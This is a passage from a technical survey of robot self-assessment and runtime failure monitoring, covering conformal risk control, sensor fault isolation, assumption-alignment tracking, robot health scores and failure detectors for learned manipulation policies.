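The size of the margin depends on a risk target, such as 5%, for how often the planner selects an infeasible route, meaning one with a measured success rate below 0.7. The software tests different margins on 100 further damaged robots and records how often this happens. It then adds an imaginary robot for which the planner always selects an infeasible route, and chooses the smallest margin that keeps the average over all 101 robots within the target. The average for the 100 tested robots therefore has to be no more than about 4% for a 5% target, and about 1% for a 2% target.

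This procedure, conformal risk control, keeps the expected rate within the target if the new robot comes from the same population as the calibration robots and faces the same kinds of mission. The target doesn't limit falls or failed missions. The rate is also calculated over all missions, including declined ones, which can make a cautious planner look safer than it is. For example, a comparison planner on H1 selected infeasible routes on 4.5% of missions, within the 5% target. But it declined 57% of missions, so about 10% of the routes it accepted were infeasible.

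#### Results of the probes

The study measured how well each method ranked successful hazard crossings above failed ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

| Method | Go2 score | H1 score | Falls per robot (Go2, H1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from before the damage | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0, 0 |
| Average of other damaged robots | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0, 0 |
| Two probes on flat ground | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.01, 0 |
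| Two selected probes | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.05, 0.07 |
| Four trials on every hazard | 0.87 | 0.85 | 17.5, 15.9 |

In the first row, a robot that kept its old model after damage ranked hazards worse than one that assumed it was an average damaged robot. Two selected probes did about as well as four trials on every hazard, with almost no falls. A good ranking doesn't mean the probabilities are accurate, because a model that put every chance of success 0.2 too high would get the same ranking score.

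At the 5% risk target, the planner with terrain predictions declined 8% of missions on Go2 and 36% on H1. A policy trained to choose a route directly declined 32% and 57%, because it could only accept its preferred route or give up. These figures somewhat understate how well such a policy can do, since training it with a fixed penalty for infeasible routes lowered the rates to 8% and 41%, though the best penalty was different for each risk target. Predicting the feasibility of whole routes worked about as well as predicting it terrain by terrain.

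More severe damage was harder to handle. On 80 Go2 robots damaged beyond the range in the training data, the planner with terrain predictions declined 47% of missions. It chose infeasible routes on only 3.5%, but the guarantee doesn't cover robots damaged beyond that range.

In the field, the probes also take time. A successful probe had to finish within six to ten seconds, so two would take up to about 20 seconds, plus the walk to a suitable slope. The study begins after the robot is damaged and doesn't include the time needed to notice the damage.

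### Isolating a faulty sensor

A faulty sensor needs a different kind of correction, because changing the simulator to fit the sensor's readings would make an accurate model less accurate. In the equations of *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026), an actuator fault changes how the robot moves, while a sensor fault changes only the measurement. In practice, a sensor fault can soon affect movement too if the controller acts on the bad reading.

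A robot with several sensors can check each one's readings against the Kalman filter's prediction. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes two responses when a sensor starts to fail this check. If the sensor's errors look random, as with a camera in heavy rain, the filter gives it less weight. If they look like a constant offset, the filter estimates the offset and subtracts it.

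In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) tested fault isolation on a simulated Go2, treating its control policy as a black box. They trained a simpler model to imitate the policy's actions, and its structure shows how much each sensor contributes to each gait correction. When a correction is abnormal for that point in the stride, the software looks for the sensor that pushed it in that direction. It then either replaces that sensor's reading with the normal value for that point or subtracts an estimated offset from it.

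The method identified the right sensor for 27 of 37 simulated faults when it could analyse 16 earlier runs with the same fault. When it worked live, without earlier runs, the robot walked successfully in 382 of 640 runs, up from 259. The same repairs would have raised that to 451 runs if the software had always picked the right sensor.

Of the monitor's 454 live triggers, 444 came 5.48 seconds after the start, the earliest moment the software was allowed to decide. The faults were present from the first step, so the test doesn't measure how quickly the method would catch a sensor that fails halfway through a task. The monitor never triggered in 64 healthy runs, which is encouraging, but those runs total only 21 minutes of walking.

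### Where the time goes

The supervisor can respond only after five delays: detection, diagnosis, simulation, transmission and the supervisor's reaction. The table lists these delays for the search robot, which keeps driving across the rubble while its software works. The detection delay comes from the example above, and the simulation time is the average from the 2024 ET-GOA experiments. The other three values are assumptions.

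| Stage | Duration | Time on the mission clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 s | 32 s |
| Diagnosis and map update | 2 s | 34 s |
| Simulation | 46 s | 80 s |
| Transmission | 1 s | 81 s |
| Human response | 5 s | 86 s |

The robot reaches its goal at 66 seconds, so the warning that it will be late arrives 15 seconds after it has finished.

The surprise check adds almost nothing to the total time. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, it averaged 0.003 seconds, compared with 46.17 seconds for a triggered reassessment. The simulations did not count assessment time toward their 60-second target. This made it easier to compare estimates from different thresholds, but it also means that the accuracy results assume no task time passes while the robot computes.

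A robot moving at 0.5 m per second covers 23 m in 46 seconds, more than twice the length of the test area. By the time the answer is ready, it describes a position the robot has already left. The software could predict where the robot will be when the simulations finish and start them from there, but that prediction relies on the same model that has just been wrong.

Stopping avoids this problem but uses up the available time. If the search robot stopped at 32 seconds for a 46-second assessment, it would learn that it was going to be 6 seconds late, but the stop would delay it by another 46 seconds, so it would finish at 112 seconds.

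In the live demonstrations, the 100-second target did include assessment time, and the robot reassessed twice after the start. If each reassessment had taken 46 seconds, as in the simulations, only eight seconds would have been left for driving, so the live ones were probably much quicker.

Transmission time is negligible in a laboratory but can be the longest delay in space. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that unexpected positions, movements or contacts often require reassessment on the ground. A rover in this situation has to stop or follow a safe default long before anyone can reply.

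### The accuracy of a quick estimate

Fewer simulated runs give a faster answer but a rougher one. If the true chance of success in the model is p, the share of successes in n independent runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 for ten runs and 0.05 for a hundred. A hundred runs would take nearly eight minutes at the ET-GOA simulator's speed if done one after another.

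With ten runs, a robot with even odds of success will estimate its success rate at 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, in about a third of its assessments. Two assessments in a row could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance, and a supervisor might think the robot's odds had changed. GOA also depends on how early or late the runs are, so this calculation doesn't give its exact error, but a GOA score based on ten runs also varies by chance.

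Extra runs reduce only this random error. If the model leaves out the rubble, a thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of 60 seconds, but the robot would still take 66. When time is short, it is usually better to correct the model than to add runs.

### Shortening the wait

The simplest way to save time is to run the simulations in parallel. If the ten ET-GOA simulations ran in sequence, each took about 4.6 seconds, so ten processors could finish them all in roughly that time. A hundred processors could run a hundred simulations in the same time, reducing the standard error to 0.05. Graphics processors make this realistic for some simulators. Munn and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated humanoids in parallel to test their monitor. A small robot may not have the power or cooling for such hardware. In the live ET-GOA tests, the assessment ran on a separate laptop, so the robot depended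 on its wireless link.

A surrogate predictor learns from earlier runs to predict outcomes directly, so most of the simulation happens before the mission. Israelsen and colleagues include such predictors among their ways of computing self-confidence, and the terrain model of Iqbal and Kumar works this way. Their benchmark needed about 146,000 simulated runs for Go2 and 109,000 for H1, but after the two probes, a new robot needs only a short calculation. However, a surrogate can account only for the kinds of damage in its training data.

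The software can save time by stopping the simulations once the decision is settled. Suppose the supervisor will let the robot continue only if at least seven of ten simulated runs succeed. The software can stop at the seventh success or the fourth failure, because further runs can't change the decision. For a blocked robot that fails every run, this takes four runs and 18 seconds instead of ten runs and 46 seconds. For a robot with an even chance of success in each run, it takes about 7.4 runs on average, or 34 seconds. The ET-GOA experiments didn't try this.

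Once the surprise check has triggered, the robot can send a provisional warning before running any simulation, such as "Progress doesn't match predictions; reassessing." In the rubble example, the supervisor would see this at about 33 seconds instead of 81, but every false trigger would also reach the supervisor. The robot could instead slow down or stop without sending a message, as the humanoid monitor in *RAPT* does. Its check takes 1.63 milliseconds and can start a safe stop or a controlled fall, and the diagnosis is done afterwards.

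### When a reassessment is worth its time

Some reassessments aren't worth doing, because no result would change what the robot or supervisor does next. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus what is lost by waiting for it.

Suppose a failed run loses the team 100 seconds and a takeover by the supervisor loses 30. After a trigger, there is a 70% chance that the robot is still fine, with a 90% chance of success, and a 30% chance that it is in trouble, with a 20% chance of success. Letting it continue loses 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 31 seconds on average, so taking over is slightly better. With a perfect assessment, the supervisor could take over only when the robot is in trouble, and the average loss would fall to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 seconds.

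The assessment therefore saves 14 seconds, which justifies a 5-second stop with parallel runs but not a 46-second stop. A real assessment based on ten runs would save somewhat less because it is sometimes wrong. If the robot has a 99% chance of being in trouble, even a perfect assessment saves only 0.2 seconds, so the supervisor should take over at once.

A robot rarely has such exact costs and probabilities, but it can often use a rougher test, which is whether the possible explanations lead to different outcomes. The three explanations for the search robot's delay lead to finishing times of 54, 66 and 88 seconds. Whichever is right, the robot will meet a deadline of 100 seconds and miss one of 50 seconds. Finding out which is right is worthwhile only if the deadline is between 54 and 88 seconds.

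## Tracking assumptions, robot health and task progress

A robot can also reassess its competence faster by storing sensor readings from many earlier runs, along with how each run ended. During a new task, it only has to look up stored moments that resemble the present one. It can do this at every time step, without waiting for something unexpected to happen or running a simulation.

Cao, Gautam and colleagues developed assumption-alignment tracking (AAT) in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. With AAT, the robot compares moments by how well the assumptions behind its software hold.

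### From broken assumptions to a success estimate

The designers first list the assumptions behind each of the robot's algorithms. In the paper's navigation example, a simulated robot drives to its charger using images from an overhead camera. Its mapping software assumes that the images are up to date and that nothing else in view is blue like the robot or red like the charger. Its path planner assumes nothing else moves, and its controller assumes the robot drives straight at the expected speed.

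The designers then write an alignment checker for each assumption they can test. Each checker is a function that compares the assumption with recent sensor data and returns a yes, a no or a number. They also write a few progress checkers, which measure quantities such as average speed and the share of the distance covered. The designers don't need to predict what might go wrong to write a progress checker, because most serious faults eventually slow the robot.

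Alignment checkers can be noisy, so the software smooths their readings:

new value = 0.3 × old value + 0.7 × latest reading

If a reading changes from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed value reaches 0.91 after two steps. A single false reading of 1 fades to 0.06 after two more steps.

Next, the planner calculates how long the rest of the task would take if every assumption held. AAT multiplies this by a scaling coefficient, η:

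predicted total time = time elapsed + η × planned remaining time

The software can calculate η for every moment of a past run because the run's end time is on record. If the planner predicted 20 more seconds and the robot took 30, η was 1.5. During a new task, the software finds the stored moments whose checker values are most similar to the current ones, gives the closest matches the most weight, and uses their η values to predict when the robot will finish.

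Suppose the search robot is 32 seconds into its drive and has 14 m left, which would take 28 seconds at full speed. The table shows five invented neighbours from past runs.

| η in the past run | Weight | Predicted finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 57 s |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 59 s |
| 1.20 | 0.35 | 66 s |
| 1.30 | 0.25 | 68 s |
| 2.00 | 0.15 | 88 s |

The estimated chance of success is the total weight of the neighbours that meet the standard. It is 0.25 with a 60-second deadline and 0.85 with a 70-second deadline. The robot can make this estimate without identifying the rubble, as long as its past runs include similar driving.

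### The three case studies

For the navigation study, Cao and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, with time limits from 60 to 300 seconds. They varied the camera's noise and distortion, the robot's speed and how far its wheels pulled to one side. They used two mazes for training data and the other two for testing. In every maze, runs with more broken assumptions tended to take longer (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89).

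The second study used a grid maze in which the robot's moves did not always go as intended and its sensors were right 99% of the time. The robot planned its route using an assumed maze that could differ from the real one. In the training runs, at most one feature of the assumed maze was wrong, such as the walls or the reliability of the robot's moves. In the test runs, two were wrong, to test whether AAT could handle harder cases than those it had learned from.

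In the third study, a real Sawyer robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. The team used 30 runs for training and 30 for testing. In 20 runs from each set, they altered camera settings such as hue and brightness, which often made the robot miss or misidentify blocks.

In all three studies, AAT gave successful runs higher estimates on average than failed ones. Alignment checkers separated the two groups earlier than progress checkers did, especially in the navigation and block studies, where an overhead camera showed the whole scene from the start. The grid-maze robot sensed only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around before it could discover that its map was wrong.

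### When conditions changed during the task

Cao and colleagues also changed the conditions partway through six runs. The table shows how the estimated chance of success responded with alignment checkers, progress checkers and both together.

| Task and change | Alignment only | Progress only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: camera noise begins at 60 s | Falls at once | Falls much later | Falls at an intermediate speed |
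| Navigation: camera noise ends at 60 s | Rises almost at once | Rises much later | Rises almost at once, but by less |
| Navigation: wheel damage at 60 s | Stays high for a long time | Stays high for a long time | Stays high for a long time |
| Grid maze: new walls at step 15 | Falls for two steps, recovers, then reacts to collisions at step 36 | Falls sharply after step 29 | Reacts to both the walls and the collisions |
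| Blocks: camera settings change at 54 s | Falls quickly | Falls quickly | Falls quickly |
| Blocks: a person keeps moving the target block until 60 s | Stays high | Predicts failure by 30–40 s, recovers slowly | Predicts failure by 30–40 s, recovers faster |

The wheel damage made the robot drive in circles when it tried to go straight. The alignment checkers detected the broken assumptions, but the pull to one side was at least twice as strong as any in the training runs. AAT scales the weights of the nearest neighbours to add up to 1 even if they are all far away, so it based its estimate on robots with milder damage, many of which had presumably reached the charger.

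In the grid maze, a checker detected the new walls one step after they appeared. The estimate soon recovered because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From step 29 the robot often hit walls, but no alignment checker covered collisions. The progress checkers counted the collisions, so the estimate that used both kinds of checker was the best in this run.

In the last block run, a person interfered by moving blocks. The checker for unexpected movement didn't work properly, and the training data contained no similar interference. Only the progress checkers detected the problem. After the person stopped moving blocks, the robot finished the task in less than 100 seconds.

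These runs reasonably support using both kinds of checker. But the paper plots the estimates without measuring the size or delay of each response, and it includes only one run of each change, so it can't show how often AAT would catch such changes or how often the estimate would fall without cause.

In one ordinary block run, the room's lighting changed slightly by accident after 20 seconds, and several alignment checkers detected broken assumptions. The robot still estimated that it was more likely to succeed than fail, partly because the training data included similar cases and the checkers for missing blocks found nothing wrong. It finished in just under a minute. A rule that triggered on any broken assumption would have raised a false alarm in this run.

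### A second model to judge the first

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, address the problem of distant neighbours. They add a second model that estimates the chance that AAT's prediction of success or failure is correct. It uses four pieces of information:

- the average distance to the nearest past moments
- the probability AAT gives to the outcome it predicts
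- the elapsed time as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task completed

The second model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It is trained on runs that weren't used to train AAT, so it can learn where AAT's predictions were right and wrong.

The team evaluated both models with a calibration error and the same kind of ranking score Iqbal and Kumar used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a robot reports a 90% chance of success in 100 cases and succeeds 70 times, the gap is 20 percentage points.

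| Model | Navigation: ranking | Navigation: calibration error | Robot arm: ranking | Robot arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAT | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| AAT with the second model's training data added | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

AAT's percentages for the robot arm could mislead a supervisor. Their calibration error averaged 24 points, which could easily make a likely failure look like a success. Two standard corrections, which adjust the probabilities without changing their order, removed most of the calibration error in both tasks.

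The increase in ranking score from 0.774 to 0.948 is harder to interpret. AAT's score measures how well it separates successes from failures, while the second model's measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, so the increase doesn't mean the robot became that much better at predicting success. In navigation, just giving AAT the extra data produced the highest ranking score.

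A robot could combine the models by reversing doubtful predictions. If AAT predicts success but the second model gives that prediction only a 20% chance of being correct, the estimated chance of success is 20%, so the robot would predict failure instead. Cao and colleagues leave the best way of combining the models to future work.

The distance to past moments seems the most promising of the four inputs for unfamiliar damage, such as the faulty wheel, but the evidence is mixed. Removing this input from the robot-arm model lowered the ranking score from 0.948 to 0.912 but reduced the calibration error from 2.6% to 1.6%. The study's listed running conditions also don't include faults that begin partway through a task.

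### Robot vitals and robot health

Some continuous methods don't try to predict the outcome. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, adapt the way hospitals combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a score of how ill a patient is. They convert each of five signals, or vitals, into a "probability of suffering", meaning the probability that the robot is seriously impaired:

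- **Progress towards the goal:** the value rises if the robot stops approaching its goal or moves away.
- **Vertical jerk:** sudden changes in vertical acceleration can mean that the robot might tip over.
- **Position disagreement:** spinning wheels suggest movement even when other sensors show that the robot is stuck. The value rises by 0.2 for each second that the gap between the position estimates keeps changing, up to 1.
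- **Speed:** the value is about 0.1 after one second at a standstill and 0.9 after four. Driving above the maximum speed has the same effect.
- **Laser noise:** noisy distance readings can spoil the robot's map.

The researchers chose these functions from preliminary experiments and experience with several robots. They give the vitals equal weight and combine them into one probability, p, at each moment. Health over a period is then:

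health = Σ p log p

Health is always zero or negative, and higher values are supposed to mean a healthier robot, but the formula also gives high values when p is high. If p is the average of the five vitals and the logarithm is natural, a robot driving normally might have a p of 0.02 and contribute −0.08 per time step. A robot that has stood still for four seconds might have a p of 0.33 and contribute −0.37. If all five vitals reached 0.9, the contribution would be −0.09, almost the same as for the healthy robot. This happens because the formula is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty, and there is little uncertainty about a robot that is almost certainly impaired. Averaging p itself would avoid this.

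The problem may not have affected the experiments much, since a single fault rarely disturbs all five vitals. In simulation, a four-wheeled Husky robot drove across areas with different amounts of rough ground and laser noise, with 15 runs in each of ten conditions. Without rough ground or laser noise, the robot finished in 40 seconds on average and had an average health of −0.7. In conditions with both, average health ranged from about −1.2 to −1.5. Across all the runs, health correlated with completion time at −0.93.

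A real Husky then made 14 runs at each of three difficulty levels, which involved obstacles, a loose high-friction mat and laser noise. The correlation was −0.77. Health fell when the robot slowed to plan around obstacles and recovered afterwards. It dropped below −1.4 in runs where the robot got stuck or couldn't find a way through.

These correlations partly reflect how the score works, because a robot that stops takes longer and also loses health for stopping. They also compare average health over a whole run with the run's duration, so they support health as a measure of how much trouble the robot had, but they don't show whether low health halfway through predicts a late finish.

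A health score also doesn't account for the deadline, so low health alone doesn't mean the task will fail. AAT accounts for the deadline by comparing each predicted finishing time with the standard.

A health score can be useful because a robot may need help before anyone can tell whether its task will fail. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that low health could start a recovery routine or show a supervisor of several robots which one needs attention first. AAT could also use vitals as additional checkers and learn how they relate to success, since Cao and colleagues regard vitals as checks on whether the robot's software produces the behaviour its designers expected.

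### Updating a task action by action

Many tasks consist of separate actions, such as driving to a shelf, grasping a part and carrying it back. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) describes how a robot can use its record on each action to estimate its chance of completing the whole task and the time it will need. For each action, the robot stores what must be true before it starts, what counts as success, how often the action has succeeded and how long it took. For a simple sequence, the robot multiplies the actions' chances of success and adds up their expected times, as Iqbal and Kumar did for the stretches of a route.

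Suppose the search robot has to reach a door, open it, enter the room and return, with success chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. Its overall chance of success is 0.62. Once the door is open, only the last two actions remain, so the chance rises to 0.86.

The robot also updates its record with the result of each action. If it has opened 20 of 25 doors, another success raises its success rate from 0.80 to 0.81, and a failure lowers it to 0.77. This method suits gradual learning but responds slowly to sudden damage. If the gripper breaks, five failures in a row lower the rate only to 0.67.

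The product can also be too pessimistic, because an action may fail in a way that doesn't affect later actions. Frasca and Scheutz therefore simulate the sequence using the stored success rates and times. In their example, a robot picks up a tray called a caddy, drives to a desk and puts the caddy down. If the caddy slips, the simulated robot can still drive to the desk, but the task fails there because it has nothing to put down. If the only problem is that its arm isn't fully raised, the task can still succeed, because no later action requires a raised arm. These simulations track only facts such as "holding the caddy", so they don't need a detailed physics model.

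The researchers tested this with a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. It practised fetching each part 25 times and assembling a full caddy 25 times. They compared 15 simulated runs with 15 real ones for each of two tasks. The predicted completion times were close to the real ones for fetching a large gear but much less accurate for the full assembly. The simulations also did not predict the robot's failure to deliver the caddy when its software couldn't find a path for the arm.

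Frasca and Scheutz made these predictions before the tasks began, so the results don't show how well the estimate would track a task in progress. An earlier version, in *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020), could answer questions during a task. A small humanoid Nao robot paused in the middle of a dance and correctly named its previous, current and next steps. But its estimated chance of completing the dance still included the steps it had finished, so the estimate would have stayed at 0.9. After the dance, it rose to 0.917, the value one more success would give if the 0.9 were based on five earlier attempts. Frasca and Scheutz's later framework can simulate a sequence from any starting state, so it could estimate the chance of completing just the remaining actions.

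### Comparison with simulated reassessment

The table compares these methods with event-triggered simulation, as in ET-GOA.

| Method | Preparation | Response to an unforeseen fault | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered simulation | A simulator and a choice of indicators | Triggers if an indicator is disturbed, but the new estimate needs a corrected simulator | Confidence of reaching the target |
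| AAT | Checkers and past runs, including failures | May use misleading past runs, though progress checkers help later | Chance of meeting the standard |
| Robot health | Vitals and thresholds tuned to the robot | Falls if the fault affects a vital | Current degradation |
| Action records | A list of actions and repeated practice | Changes slowly as failures accumulate | Chance of success and expected time |

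AAT depends most heavily on training data. Because η is relative to the planner's own prediction, it can carry over to routes of different lengths, as it did between the navigation mazes. But in those training runs, each fault lasted the whole run. A search robot trained this way would probably predict slow driving for the rest of the route and a finish at 88 seconds, while a simulator that includes the remaining 3 m of rubble predicts 66 seconds.

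AAT also takes a lot of design work. It required more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the navigation robot's own algorithms. Cao and colleagues agree with Israelsen and colleagues that checking every assumption may be infeasible, but found that a robot doesn't need every checker. After 10% of a navigation task, every subset of checkers they tried separated successes from failures well. Checking only the sensors gave a good balance of accuracy and effort, though a different robot might need a different subset.

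Software could write some of the checks. In one test of *iAm.md*, a code-writing agent given a document about the robot took 50 minutes to build a set of checks and complete a verified task, though only four of ten grasps succeeded. Without the document, all 19 of its grasp attempts failed, and it hadn't finished when its 110-minute limit ran out.

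## Triggers for learned control policies

ET-GOA compares a robot's actual positions with predicted ones, and AAT compares its situation with assumptions that designers wrote down. A learned control policy is a neural network that turns camera images, and sometimes a written instruction, directly into movements. It often comes with neither predictions nor written assumptions. Suppose the search robot has an arm and uses such a policy to clear bricks from a doorway. The policy outputs the arm's next few movements but doesn't predict where a brick will be in ten seconds, so the robot has no forecast to check against the camera image.

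Most of these policies learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations. A diffusion policy generates movements by starting with random numbers and removing noise from them step by step. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy builds on a large model pretrained on images and text, so it can follow written instructions and attempt many tasks.

Many policies plan in short chunks. A policy might output 16 movements, carry out the first 8 and then plan again from a new image. The plans are partly random, and two very different ones can both be good. For example, if a pipe stands in front of the brick, the arm can reach around either side. A runtime monitor, which scores the policy's risk of failure as it runs, therefore can't treat every difference between plans as a sign of trouble.

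### Successive plans that disagree

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), compares consecutive plans where they overlap. In the example above, movements 9 to 16 appear in both the first and second plans. Sentinel samples many versions of each plan and measures how far apart the two sets are. A policy that has settled on the left side of the pipe should still go left in its next plan. If it keeps switching sides, the distances grow.

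This part of Sentinel, called STAC, adds up the distances from the start of the run and triggers when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs. The sum can reveal mild jitter that no single reading would show, but it also grows during normal operation. Suppose each new plan adds 0.5, successful runs end after 20 plans with a total of about 10, and the threshold is 12. An arm that is stuck but plans consistently passes the threshold only at the 25th plan, after a successful run would have ended. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that accumulated scores detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer.

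Sampling many plans is also slow. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that STAC took 1.45 seconds per check with 256 sampled plans, while the paper's own monitor took 0.04 seconds or less.

### A second model that judges progress

A policy can also fail consistently, for example by putting every brick back in the doorway. Sentinel detects these failures with a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the run as fine or failing. GPT-4o, the model used in 2024, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that is merely making no progress rarely needs to be stopped immediately.

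Together, the two parts detected over 97% of the failures of diffusion policies on simulated and real tasks, 18% more than either part alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also separates erratic behaviour from lack of progress.

### Unfamiliar observations

Another approach checks whether the robot's observations resemble those from successful runs. One version, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs using only observations from successful runs. Their outputs usually differ more on unfamiliar observations than on ones similar to the training data, so the size of the difference serves as the score.

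Xu and colleagues tested this method and several others in a system called FAIL-Detect. Their preferred score comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise. The monitor squares the network's outputs for a new observation and adds them up. If the conversion works perfectly, the sum follows a chi-square distribution, like the squared distance behind the surprise index. A large sum marks an unlikely observation. Unlike the surprise index, this score uses a network that learned what is normal from data, not from simulated runs.

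A policy may succeed in unfamiliar conditions, such as when it handles a red brick after seeing only grey ones. Römer and colleagues found that one detector of unfamiliarity, which measures the distance to clusters of familiar observations, raised a false alarm in 76% of successful runs. The scores can also miss visual changes. Xu and colleagues noticed that their scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

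FIPER, the monitor developed by Römer and colleagues, uses a second score, the entropy of a batch of sampled plans. Entropy is low when the plans fall into a few distinct groups and high when they scatter. Plans that pass the pipe on either side have high variance but low entropy, so FIPER doesn't treat them as uncertain. It sums each score over a short window of recent steps and triggers only when both sums pass their thresholds. A red brick that the policy knows how to grip should raise only the first score.

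### The policy's internal features

A neural network computes intermediate values, called features, as it turns an image into movement. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small classifier that takes these features from the last layer of a VLA and scores how likely the run is to fail. It is trained on successful and failed runs, which need labels only for how they ended, not for when they went wrong. The classifier adds less than a millisecond to each step.

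The classifier is designed to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. In one simulated benchmark, features from failing runs clustered in the same region of feature space whatever the task, so a classifier trained on dropped pots might recognise a dropped brick. The pattern was much weaker on a real robot with more varied tasks.

### Supplying the missing forecast

A learned world model can let a monitor compare expected and actual results, which the policy alone can't do. The model predicts the next camera image, or a compressed version of it, from the current image and the planned movement. The monitor then scores the difference between the prediction and the actual image. The Bayesian surprise method described earlier is closely related.

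A world model can also predict further ahead. Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Huihan Liu and others in which a world model predicts future features and a classifier classifies them as likely failures or not. In principle this gives an earlier warning, but the classifier has to be trained on failed runs. Monitoring the world model's prediction error doesn't require failed runs, but like other tests of unfamiliarity it can raise false alarms, because the model may predict an unfamiliar scene badly even when the policy can handle it.

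### A threshold that changes during the task

Each of these methods produces a score whose normal level varies during a run. For example, gripping a brick might always score higher than reaching for it. A constant threshold has to be high enough for gripping, which makes it too lenient for the rest of the run. FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE therefore use a conformal threshold that varies over time.

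The designer collects successful runs and splits them into two groups. The first group gives the mean score and the usual spread at each moment. For each run in the second group, the software finds the largest deviation above the mean, measured in units of that spread. (The formula printed by Xu and colleagues subtracts in the opposite order, which would measure deviations below the mean.) A high-ranking value among these deviations, h, then sets the threshold:

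threshold(t) = mean(t) + h × spread(t)

The table shows invented scores for the brick task, with four runs in the second group.

| | Reaching (2 s) | Gripping (4 s) | Lifting (6 s) | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of first group | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | |
| Spread of first group | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | |
| Run 1 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Run 2 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Run 3 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
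| Run 4 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Threshold with h = 1.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 | |

A score of 5 while reaching triggers an alarm, but a score of 8 while gripping doesn't. A constant threshold set at the highest calibration score, 8.4, would have missed the score of 5.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its largest deviation is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth alongside the other four. The chance that it exceeds them all, and so causes any false alarm during the run, is therefore at most 20%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs in the second group. Römer and colleagues set limits from 1% to 10%, and calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only ten for each real one. By this ranking argument, ten runs can't support a limit below 9%.

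The guarantee applies to each run, so if the arm moves one brick every 20 seconds, a 5% limit allows nine false alarms an hour. The guarantee also covers only successful runs, so it doesn't set a minimum rate for detecting failures.

#### When deployment differs from calibration

Suppose dust on the camera lens adds 1.5 to every score but the policy still works. All four calibration runs in the table would then trigger an alarm. The ranking argument no longer holds, because the new runs take place under different conditions from the old ones.

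A change in timing can have the same effect. If the arm pauses for two seconds before gripping, an ordinary gripping score of 6 comes after the threshold has dropped to 4.5. The threshold allows for such pauses only if the calibration runs included them.

Xu and colleagues saw this on a real two-armed robot folding a towel. They calibrated with the towel lying flat, then crumpled it and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. The policy still succeeded in 58% of 50 runs, but often slowly and jerkily. In tests like this, most of their scores gave many more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating with successes from the new conditions helped, but a robot can't do that for a change nobody expected. The thresholds held up better in simulation when the experimenters raised a camera by 10 cm mid-run.

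New tasks cause similar trouble. When *SAFE* calibrated its threshold on familiar tasks and applied it to unfamiliar ones, false alarms exceeded the limit on three of five benchmarks.

### Detection rates, false alarms and warning times

FIPER's tests covered five tasks. A simulated Franka arm sorted and stacked blocks, and a simulated agent pushed a T-shaped object into place. A real Franka arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape, and a real mobile robot pushed a chair. The table averages results over the five tasks. The alarm time is a share of the longest time allowed for a run and covers only detected failures.

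| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, varying over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Varying over time, without the guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |

Römer and colleagues base their main results on the last row, which has the best balance of accuracy and speed but more than a third of successful runs flagged. Even the two guaranteed thresholds gave more false alarms than their limits, which averaged 5.5%. The likely reason is that the tests included successful runs in altered scenes. Requiring both signs helped a great deal. With the first threshold, triggering on either sign alone would have flagged 82% of successful runs. Performance also varied widely by task, from 96% balanced accuracy for the chair to 66% for sorting. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures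 detected and the share of successes left alone.)

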